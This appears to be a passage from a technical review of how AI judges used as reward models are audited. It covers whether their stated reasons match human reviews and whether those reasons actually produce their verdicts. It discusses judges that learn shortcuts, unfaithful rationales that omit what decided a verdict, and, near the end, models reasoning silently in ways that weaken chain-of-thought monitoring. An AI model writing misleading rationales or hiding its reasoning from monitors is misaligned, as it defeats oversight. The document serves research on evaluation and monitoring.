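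Reasons are also harder to use as labels than verdicts. Two people can agree that a response is better, one because it is accurate and the other because it answers the whole question, and both can be right. Sun and colleagues point out that a rationale may differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. Lai and colleagues accept that a valid rationale can differ from the reference, but think this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their check. They take this agreement with the reference as a sign that good preference data has a fairly objective logic. But the same model wrote the reference explanations and did the checking, so the agreement may partly reflect tendencies that strong models share. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compared models with separate points taken from human reviews, even the best model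 recovered only about 40 percent of the points.

Annotators don't write down everything they notice, either. The reasons that Hong and colleagues used were one or two sentences long. A reason that short can name the deciding factor, but it will leave out most of what the annotator checked. A judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the annotator missed or didn't mention.

People often disagree on subjective tasks. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three annotators reviewed each of 350 creative-writing examples, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. These make a cleaner test, but they are probably also the examples where the choice was clearest, and a judge most needs guidance on the ones that were removed. The Alibaba researchers add that critiques from one group of people may not suit another region or culture.

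There is also no independent way to check reasons on such tasks, and a language model's judgment isn't a reliable substitute for human reasons. On the same 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels on 24 when it assessed the critiques directly, and on 42 when it compared their main arguments with the human critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 36 without the human critiques and 45 with them.

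### The case for training on verdicts alone

Raychev and colleagues' comparison of training methods showed that verdict-only training makes verdicts more accurate. An 8-billion-parameter judge that Lai and colleagues trained this way improved from 82.7 to 89.2 percent on RewardBench 2. Wrong verdicts nearly always come with bad critiques, so lowering the probability of wrong judgments also removes many bad critiques. The label is therefore a good guide to which judgments to discourage, but a much weaker guide to which ones to encourage.

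There is also a theoretical argument that the reasoning should improve by itself. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, consider a model whose reasoning is sound with probability p. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with probability β. For a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

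sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training favours sound reasoning on average without ever checking it.

The toy judge above has p = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.5, which makes σ about 0.46. Its sound rationales get an average advantage of +0.65 and its unsound ones get −0.44. Training therefore favours sound rationales, even though 43 percent of the rewarded judgments are unsound. The effect is weaker than in maths, where β = 0.01 gives advantages of +1.21 and −0.81.

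Wen and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics by comparing a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on final answers. They counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and another model accepted its reasoning. The trained model did better at every number of attempts per problem, up to 1,024.

The results for judges are mostly the opposite. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of right verdicts with unsound rationales rose from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Right verdicts with sound rationales fell from 44.5 to 40.1 percent of all judgments. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* similarly reports that the share of human reasons a judge recovered fell from 25 to 21 percent after verdict-only training. A second judge, trained on reasons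 as well, had an almost identical verdict-reward curve, so a developer watching only that curve would not have noticed the difference in reasoning.

The theorem can be correct and still not account for this, because it treats all unsound reasoning as one group. Suppose half of the toy judge's unsound rationales use a shortcut, such as preferring the more detailed response, that is right 90 percent of the time, and the other half are right 10 percent of the time. Unsound rationales are still right half the time on average. The shortcut now gets an advantage of (0.9 − 0.7)/0.46 ≈ +0.44, not far below the +0.65 for sound reasoning, while the other half gets −1.31, so training reinforces the shortcut and removes the other unsound rationales.

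If the labels are noisy, a shortcut may match them more often than careful reasoning does. In that case, α is less than β and the theorem's assumption fails. A shortcut is also easier to learn than checking. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* examined the rationales and found that the judge had replaced laborious verification with easier cues that earned about the same reward.

A developer could reply that none of this matters if nobody uses the reasons. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that learned rewards lack calibration above all. If a reward model gives a set of responses 0.8, about 80 percent of them should be correct, and this should remain true as the policy changes. A reward can be calibrated in this sense without any written reasons, and the paper also objects to how much compute judges use when they repeatedly write long critiques.

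Some results support judging without written reasoning. On PandaLM Test, a benchmark of human preferences, the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* agreed with the labels 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for the version trained to answer immediately. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 puzzle and maths tasks. On tasks where its written reasoning ended up vague and had little influence on the answer, a version trained to answer directly did about as well. These tasks didn't involve judging, but they show that rewarding answers can improve them without making the reasoning useful. For a judge on such a task, writing a rationale would take extra computation and bring little benefit.

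### What would settle the question

People who read a judge's reasons to audit it or to learn why a response failed need those reasons to be sound. There is disagreement about whether the reasons must also be sound when a judge only supplies rewards. Developers can ignore the rationale in that case if the judge's verdict accuracy on a benchmark carries over to the responses a policy writes during training. A shortcut like "prefer the more detailed response" may be right on most benchmark pairs, but a policy can learn to add detail until the shortcut no longer picks the better response.

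The most useful experiment would train policies with judges that have equal verdict accuracy but differ in the quality of their reasons. Lai and colleagues came close with the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model and Qwen3-14B without further training. The two judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3 the rationales were unsound for 59.0 percent of the Reward Reasoning Model's correct verdicts and 40.0 percent of Qwen3-14B's. Reward rose steadily with both judges, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed. This suggests that the quality of the reasons matters even when nobody reads them. However, the judges also differed in size, base model and training, and any of these could have caused the collapse.

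A cleaner test would start both judges from the same model, train them on the same pairs, and stop when their verdicts were equally accurate. It would add a third judge that is just as accurate but gives no reasons. As the policy changed, all three judges' verdicts would be checked against fresh human labels. If the judge with sound reasons stayed accurate for longer than the other two, that would be good evidence for supervising the reasoning. If all three lost accuracy at the same rate, developers who need only a reward could stop labelling reasons, and perhaps stop having the judge write them.

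## Checking whether the stated reasons are sound

The simplest way to check a judge's reasons is to ask another model, called a meta-judge, whether they are sound. The meta-judge does better when it can compare the judge's reasons with those that people gave for the same preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested both approaches on the 49 hand-labelled critiques mentioned earlier. The table shows how many hand labels each meta-judge matched when it gave its own opinion and when it measured the overlap (F1) between the critique's points and those people gave.

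| Meta-judge | Unaided | Comparing all points | Comparing main points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 36 |

Gemini was right 92 percent of the time when it compared main points and 73 percent when unaided. There were so few cases that the margins of error are wide, roughly 81 to 97 percent for the first figure and 60 to 84 percent for the second. Leaving out minor points helped the two stronger models, presumably because a judge can miss a minor point and still understand why one response is better.

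GPT-4o mini's results call for some caution. It got only 13 of the 49 right when unaided, while random guessing would get about 24. It got 36 right when comparing main points. These two scores add up to 49, as they would if 36 of the critiques were flawed and GPT-4o mini accepted every critique when unaided and rejected every one when comparing. This may be a coincidence. But if 36 critiques were flawed, a program that rejected every critique without reading it would match Gemini's unaided score.

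The most accurate check got 46 right. In this check, Gemini compared all points, and the only measure was recall, the share of the human points that the critique covered. The researchers stopped using recall as a training reward because their judges learned to list as many points as possible.

### Turning reviews into a checklist

The Qwen team at Alibaba built MetaJudge, a larger audit on the same principle. The procedure, described in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, collects human reasons, breaks them into single points, matches the judge's reasons to those points and calculates a score.

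The human reasons come from HelpSteer3. The researchers sampled 250 examples from each of its four domains (general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks) and had GPT-5 rewrite the annotators' comments as a list of separate points. They told GPT-5 to keep specific faults supported by the responses, drop vague remarks, merge duplicates and ignore comments that contradicted each other. They kept only examples with three to seven points, since shorter and longer lists often came from poor feedback. The resulting 1,000 examples average 4.4 points each. The researchers read 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the original comments. They also used the 207 creative-writing examples described earlier, which a different group of annotators reviewed.

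The judge under test then lists its reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict. Every model must list the same number of reasons, for instance five, so that a model can't raise its score by listing more.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In one example, a user asks for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labelled options under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and their comments produced four points:

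- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons included that A broke the limit and never named the product, and that B had dropped the "in advance" idea. They matched three of the four points, missing only the hashtags. o3-mini favoured B for its emojis, its labelled options and the heading that mentioned the limit. It didn't check whether either response kept to the limit, and its reasons matched none of the four points. A program that checked only the verdicts would mark both models as correct.

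The human list is also open to question. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters when hashtags are counted, but all four fit the limit without them. A judge that excluded the hashtags and decided that A had obeyed the limit would lose a point for a defensible reading of a vague instruction.

### Calculating rationale consistency

For each human point i and each of the judge's reasons j, a meta-judge gives a score s_ij between 0 and 1. A reason gets 1 if it identifies the same fault with its key details, and 0 if it misses the fault, contradicts the human point or is too vague to locate the problem. The program then pairs reasons with points so that the total is as high as possible:

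S = max over pairings π of Σ s_ij, for (i, j) in π

Each human point and each of the judge's reasons can appear only once in a pairing. The rationale consistency of a judge over N examples is

RC = (1/N) · Σₖ Sₖ / nₖ

where nₖ is the number of human points in example k. In the slogan example, S is 3 for o3 and n is 4, which gives 0.75.

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from earning credit more than once for the same broad remark. Suppose the judge's only reason is that A ignores the instructions, and a lenient meta-judge scores this 0.5 against each of three human points. The judge would get 1.5/3 = 0.50 if the remark could count three times, but under the rule it gets 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17.

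Rationale consistency is a form of recall, so a false reason lowers the judge's score only if it takes the place of a reason that would have matched a human point. A judge that matched all four human points and also invented a fifth fault would still score 1.0.

### What the scores mean

The best of the 19 models scored about 0.4, which means it recovered fewer than two of the human points in a typical example. Models with similar verdict accuracy often differed widely in rationale consistency. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50 percent below o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

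The paper describes models such as o3-mini as showing "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training while pursuing different ones. Here it means only that a judge predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. Nothing in the experiment suggests o3-mini was hiding anything, and a judge could give wrong reasons for a right label because checking the responses is harder than describing their layout.

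The low top score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. Each HelpSteer3 list combines comments from several people, and a careful reviewer working alone would probably miss some of their points too. A judge limited to five reasons also can't score above 5/7 (0.71) on an example with seven points. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

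Two checks suggest that these differences are fairly stable. When the team replaced Qwen3 Plus as the meta-judge with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the new scores almost perfectly matched the old ones, with an R² of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006. Models also ranked similarly on HelpSteer3 and creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place on HelpSteer3.

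Two meta-judges can agree on average but disagree about individual rationales, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Lai and colleagues compared meta-judges' pass-or-fail decisions on each rationale. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro's decisions on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-8B's had an F1 of 76 and the larger GPT-OSS-120B's had an F1 of 84. These disagreements matter more for training judges than for ranking them, because in training each rationale gets its own reward.

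### Checking for the decisive reason

The audit that Lai and colleagues developed at StepFun gives no partial credit. Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference explanations and also checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names their decisive factors. A rationale that cites poor tone fails if the reference cites a mathematical error, even though both support the same verdict.

They report two measures:

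spurious correctness = right verdicts with a failed rationale / all right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with a passed rationale / all verdicts

The fidelity score equals verdict accuracy multiplied by one minus the rate of spurious correctness. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, that is 74.1 × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 44.5. The table gives results for some of the judges on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
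|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Verdict accuracy varies by less than six points among these judges, while the fidelity score varies by 43. Models that reasoned at length before answering mostly gave sounder reasons. With extended thinking, the rate of spurious correctness fell from 20.5 to 11.7 percent for GPT-5 and from 44.8 to 34.9 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but rose from 24.9 to 29.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

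### Why the two audits disagree

Gemini 3 Pro's rationale consistency is no higher than about 0.4 in one audit, but in the other, 94 percent of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a rationale that passed. Both results can be true because the audits measure different things.

Suppose human reviewers found four faults in a response, and one of them decided their verdict. A judge that names only that fault scores 0.25 for rationale consistency but passes the StepFun audit. If it names only the three minor faults, it scores 0.75 but fails the audit. Rationale consistency therefore measures how much of the human review the judge recovers, while spurious correctness measures how often it misses the main reason.

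The audits also differ in what they cover. Spurious correctness leaves out wrong verdicts, which usually have the worst reasons, while rationale consistency includes them. The StepFun meta-judge reads the whole rationale, whereas MetaJudge reads a short list of reasons.

A developer who wants a judge's comments to help writers revise would care about coverage, but finding the decisive reason seems more important for a judge that only has to supply rewards.

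### Gemini 3 Pro's part in its own result

Gemini 3 Pro compiled the references, graded the rationales and scored highest. Its score could be inflated if the references emphasise the faults it tends to find, or if it grades explanations like its own more leniently.

On HelpSteer3, human comments limit the first effect. Lai and colleagues told Gemini to treat the findings in the annotators' reviews as true, so the reference should mostly contain the annotators' reasons, including any mistakes. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference provide only labels. For these, they told Gemini which response was preferred and asked it to explain why, citing minor differences such as tone if it found nothing more substantial. The reference will therefore contain a justification even if the label is wrong or the responses are equally good.

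Gemini's advantage was largest on PPE-Preference, where its rate of spurious correctness was 1.6 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for GPT-5 with thinking, whose verdicts were slightly more accurate. On HelpSteer3, Gemini's rate was about half of GPT-5's. One would expect this pattern if Gemini had an advantage where it supplied all the reasons itself, but its rate was also half of GPT-5's on RewardBench 2, so the evidence is mixed.

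Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading against human judgments on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B, and the two agreed with an F1 of 0.90. This supports Gemini's grading of Qwen's rationales, but doesn't test whether Gemini grades its own more leniently. The comparison between Qwen3-14B and the Reward Reasoning Model is safer, since neither did any of the grading.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, avoided both problems by planting the errors. They had GPT-4o expand a correct answer into a short explanation, then write a version with a known fault, such as a made-up fact or a missing qualification, so they knew in advance the right reason for preferring one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the seven judges tested, checked whether the rationale behind each correct verdict identified the relevant difference. On a hard subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro's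 rationales passed 83.3 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's only 44.4 percent.

Two of the seven judges were also Claude models, so the separation was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on that subset but not the best rationales, which suggests any favouritism was small. Planting errors works well for facts and logic, but planting a known fault in a poem or a message of sympathy is much harder.

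### How training on verdicts changes the reasons

Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse, as the previous section showed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3, a loss of about one sixth. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, it fell from 0.239 to 0.168, a loss of nearly a third.

The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8 percent before training to 62.0 percent after verdict-only training. Reasons that concerned only style also became more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the responses.

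One example suggests that the fall in rationale consistency somewhat overstates the damage. The task was to write a list of moves for a video-game character. The annotators complained that the weaker response renamed the game's setting, formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section. The judge matched one of these complaints before training and none after. But the trained judge pointed out two real spelling errors, including one in the character's name. Its reasons were partly true and specific, but they scored zero because the annotators hadn't listed them.

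Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a larger judge but not in a smaller one. The table shows spurious correctness before and after verdict-only training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 45.2% | 47.4% |

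For the 14-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, it fell slightly on one benchmark and rose slightly on the other two, but changes this small could be due to chance. The smaller judge's fidelity score on RewardBench 2 improved from 62.4 to 66.1 percent because it reached many more correct verdicts. Its reasoning may have been sound less often to begin with, leaving less to lose, but two models are too few to show that size made the difference.

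The spurious correctness rate also depends on the starting model. Lai and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 built on different models, and their rates on HelpSteer3 were 50.7 percent and 32.9 percent. A high rate in a finished judge therefore doesn't prove that verdict training caused it.

The wording of critiques gives weaker evidence in the same direction. On HelpSteer3, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* counted 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in the critiques of a judge trained on verdicts alone, and 4,436 in those of a judge also rewarded for matching human critiques. The verdict-only judge relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Because this compares two trained judges, it doesn't show whether the verdict-only judge's vocabulary shrank during training.

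Sun and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They scored judges on the Qwen team's 1,000 examples, using a measure that also rewards placing the matched reasons near the top. The score rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.221, after training without any pairs that contrasted the reasons behind two correct verdicts. But their method selects training judgments partly for the quality of the reasoning, so the judge wasn't trained on verdicts alone.

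### Reasons that the references miss

One HelpSteer3 example shows how a good reason can be left out of the reference checklist. A user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One annotator pointed out that the minister named Hurd was Douglas Hurd. GPT-5 left this remark out when it compiled the checklist because the remark didn't criticise either response. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, it criticised one response for bringing up Geoffrey Howe and overlooking Douglas Hurd. This criticism was true and relevant, but it matched nothing on the checklist. GPT-5 still scored 1.0 because its other reasons covered all three points on the checklist, but a judge that gave only this reason would have scored zero.

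A low score on one example is therefore a reason to read the rationale, but not enough to reject it. Scores over many examples are more useful for comparing judges, as long as the references don't favour one judge's way of reasoning.

More detailed human reasons would reduce the problem. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and explain their preference separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In about 10 percent of the pairs, the annotators preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. Separate explanations let an auditor compare a judge's remark about truthfulness with what people wrote about truthfulness.

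Mikhailov and colleagues found that checking whether a rationale supports the judge's own verdict is a poor test of soundness, though it requires no references. Judges often disagreed with the annotators and still wrote rationales consistent with their own verdicts. The check catches rationales that contradict their verdicts, which are clearly faulty, but it can miss a good argument for the wrong response.

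A rationale may match every human reason and still have played no part in producing the verdict. A judge could choose a response because it is longer, then list the faults that people would expect it to mention. Sun and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their own work, that better explanations don't establish that a judge decided for the reasons it gives.

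## Testing whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. If a judge chooses an answer for its length and then adds sound reasons, those reasons are not faithful. A false reason can still be faithful, as when a judge miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112, rejects a correct answer because of that, and gives the calculation as its reason.

Reading a rationale can't settle whether it is faithful, because it can leave out a cause of the verdict and still seem complete. Language models are poor at noticing missing steps even in mathematics. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, deleted 70 percent of the middle steps from correct solutions, and three models still rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. (They use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that each step follows and none is missing.) To find out what produced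 a verdict, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the verdict changes.

A useful first check is whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation. Most language models write from left to right, so a judge that gives its verdict first cannot have based it on the explanation that follows, though that explanation may still correctly describe what caused the verdict. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the verdict but doesn't necessarily do so.

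### Changing a cue that should not matter

The simplest test adds irrelevant information to the prompt, such as a label saying who wrote each response. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if such a cue changes neither its ranking nor its explanation. With X for the texts, C for the cue, r for the ranking and e for the explanation, this means

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

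E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. The texts stay fixed, so any systematic change must come from the cue.

In most of the experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document. The summaries were close to equal in quality. Of 100 pairs checked by two annotators, one annotator called 94 ties and the other 92. Five small open-weight judges then compared 1,000 pairs without labels, with labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older extraction program, with those labels swapped, and with placebo labels that carried no information. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when the prompt asked for a direct verdict.

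| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The cues affect all five judges. The study gives no confidence intervals, but chance alone would move a count near 500 by only about 30 either way, and most of these shifts are in the hundreds.

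It is less clear what the judges were responding to. If they favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label, swapping the labels should have pushed the counts below those in the first column, but they stayed far above. The paper's main text describes this as resistance to misleading labels, while its appendix describes it as anchoring on them. The counts suggest that having labels at all pushed most judges towards summary 1. The wording of the labels seems to have mattered less, since swapping them changed nothing for three of the five judges.

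Tapwal and colleagues also compared the explanations given with and without labels when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two embeddings as (1 − cos)/2. They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81, which imply cosines of −0.5 to −0.62. The embeddings would then point in largely opposite directions, which is hard to believe of two texts about the same summaries. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

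Tapwal and colleagues got more plausible results from a padding test, in which they added redundant text to one summary. The direct judges' explanations echoed this cue in 30 to 55 percent of cases, for instance by presenting length as detail. The rate rose to 48 to 70 percent with a prompt that listed four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). The paper describes that prompt as making the judge reason through the criteria before deciding, but the printed version has the judge give its verdict before its explanation. The explanations in both set-ups therefore came too late to influence the verdicts, so the results provide little evidence about judges that reason first.

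The paper's remedy puts the reasons first. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict. With this procedure, no condition changed a judge's rate of preferring summary 1 by more than 10 in 1,000. But the judges also declared a tie on 82 to 94 percent of the pairs. Ties were usually right here, since the summaries were nearly equal, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also be perfectly cue-invariant, and it could never identify the better response. The procedure still needs the same test on pairs where one response is clearly better.

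Tapwal and colleagues describe cue-invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge may ignore author labels and still prefer long responses, and a test that changes only the labels won't detect that preference.

Some cue tests also check whether the rationale acknowledges the cue's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the researchers planted. A short rationale may name one real cause and leave out another, so it can be incomplete without being invented. Researchers usually have a language model decide whether the text acknowledges the hint, and that model can be wrong. Human annotators agreed with only 36 percent of the cases that gpt-oss-20b marked as acknowledging the hint, compared with 80 percent for a judge based on GPT-4o.

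### Replacing the written reasons

A more direct test alters the rationale and leaves the prompt and responses alone. Mittal and Arike credit Lanham and colleagues (2023) with measuring faithfulness this way, by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting errors and then checking whether the answer changed. For a judge with input x, rationale c and altered rationale c′, the effect on a verdict v is

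π(v | x, c) − π(v | x, c′)

The invented numbers below show two patterns a developer might find. Both judges wrote a rationale favouring response A, and the table gives the probability that each then chooses A.

| Text before the verdict | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rationale | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No rationale | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| A rationale arguing for B | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Judge 1 reaches almost the same verdict whatever the text says, so its rationale is mostly decoration. Judge 2 follows the text.

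The altered rationale must not state the conclusion, or the judge can copy it. A large effect on the verdict shows only that the text as a whole matters. To test a particular reason, such as a claimed factual error, the developer has to remove only that reason. Even this can mislead when a rationale contains two reasons that would each be enough, because removing either one leaves the verdict unchanged.

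Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, ran a version of this test on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a blank output and fills in positions over many steps, in any order, so it can settle on a verdict before writing the justification that comes before it in the text. The task was to decide whether evidence supported or refuted each of 500 real-world claims. LLaDA settled on its verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt told it to write the justification first.

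Making the model write more of its justification before giving a verdict made the verdict less accurate. Accuracy was 86.2 percent with no forced delay, 79.2 percent when the model had to write half the justification first, and 71.9 percent when it had to write 90 percent first. The model often had the right verdict early and abandoned it as errors built up in the justification.

Devasier then forced the model to justify wrong verdicts. In 44 percent of cases it wrote a justification that supported the correct verdict anyway, and in the rest it mostly made logical errors or invented facts. One true claim was that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. To justify calling it false, the model wrote that the confirmation took place in September, although the evidence contained no dates. With these justifications as context and words such as "true" and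 "false" masked, the model's accuracy was 57.3 percent, compared with 97.1 percent with justifications written by people. The second figure is probably higher partly because a human justification may give the answer away even with those words masked.

The two findings are compatible. When LLaDA was unconstrained, its verdict settled too early for the finished justification to have produced it, but when a justification was already in place, the verdict followed it. A replacement test therefore shows that reasons can determine a verdict, but not that they normally do. The same problem can arise in a judge that writes from left to right. It may favour response A before it writes a word and shape the whole rationale to fit. Replacing the rationale would change the verdict, even though the original rationale only passed on an existing preference.

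One test is to compare the judge's verdicts with and without a written rationale. If the verdicts agree on nearly every pair, the reasoning seldom changes the outcome.

It is uncertain how far LLaDA's behaviour carries over to ordinary judges. Devasier tested one diffusion model, in single runs, with justifications of about 48 tokens, and the prompt already contained the evidence. A judge checking a long proof needs its intermediate steps more.

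### Reading and editing activations

Researchers who have a judge's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes on. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this for a large set of open-weight models in *Opening LLM Judges* (Microsoft Research, 2026). Their hardest test was the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface.

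The verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels 45.6 percent of the time on average, which is below chance, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe for each judge. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations h and predicts which answer people preferred:

P(first answer is better) = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the judge as it was. The best probes reached 84.6 percent.

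Much of that could come from answer length. On this benchmark, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9 percent of the time, and a probe can learn that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probes still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain some information about which answer is better that the verdicts don't reflect, though less than the first figure suggests.

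The gap also depends on the benchmark. On JudgeBench, where length does little to predict which answer is correct, a simpler probe scored 54.0 percent and the order-averaged verdicts scored 54.5 percent. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, the probes had no clear advantage.

A probe reads activations but can't show whether they affect the verdict, so Mukherjee and Sitaram edited them in 41 of the judges. They ran each judge on a pair of answers and again with the answers swapped, then copied the activations at one layer from the swapped run into the original run and let it finish. This already flipped the verdict on most pairs at a median of 58 percent of the way through the network, whereas a standard method that needs no training could not read the verdict until about 91 percent. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths, on 8 to 12 pairs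 per judge.

Other edits targeted known biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, reduced position bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. Removing a direction in the activations that represents length turned the judge's preference for longer answers into a slight preference for shorter ones, but did not improve its agreement with human labels.

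Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- Someone can decode the human preference from the judge's activations.
- Changing the activations can change the verdict.
- The judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

The probes establish the decoding claim and the edits establish the influence claim, but the study does not establish that the judge used the decoded information, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A probe is trained on human labels that the judge never had, so it may detect a feature of the answers that the judge's computation does not use. How early an edit could flip a judge's verdict was also almost unrelated to how much that judge's probe gained (a correlation of 0.06), so the two measurements seem to capture different things.

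The judges in these experiments did not write reasoning before the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram read each verdict from the model's probabilities for the verdict tokens, so the study cannot show whether a written rationale is faithful. The 58 percent refers to depth within the computation of a single token. In a judge that reasons first, hundreds of tokens come before that computation and may already have determined the verdict. An appendix lists a figure of about 0.80 for verdicts apparently settled before the reasoning, but doesn't explain how the researchers obtained it.

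The method could extend to reasoning judges, however. A researcher could train a probe to predict the judge's final verdict and apply it before the rationale begins and after each sentence. If the prediction were as accurate at the start as at the end, the reasoning would probably add little. But an early prediction may be right simply because the case is easy, so the researcher would then need to edit the activations at the start and see whether both the rationale and the verdict changed.

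### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Judges built from newer models may depend less on the reasoning they write. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story on the report, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A judge built from such a model could check a solution internally and then write a rationale that left out whatever had decided the verdict.

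The institute's tests did not involve judges, and a model that can reason silently may still use the reasoning it writes. But the trend is likely to continue, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to better reasoning without written steps. Developers who replace the model behind a judge should therefore repeat the faithfulness tests, even if the new judge's verdicts are more accurate and its rationales read better.

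### Using the tests in practice

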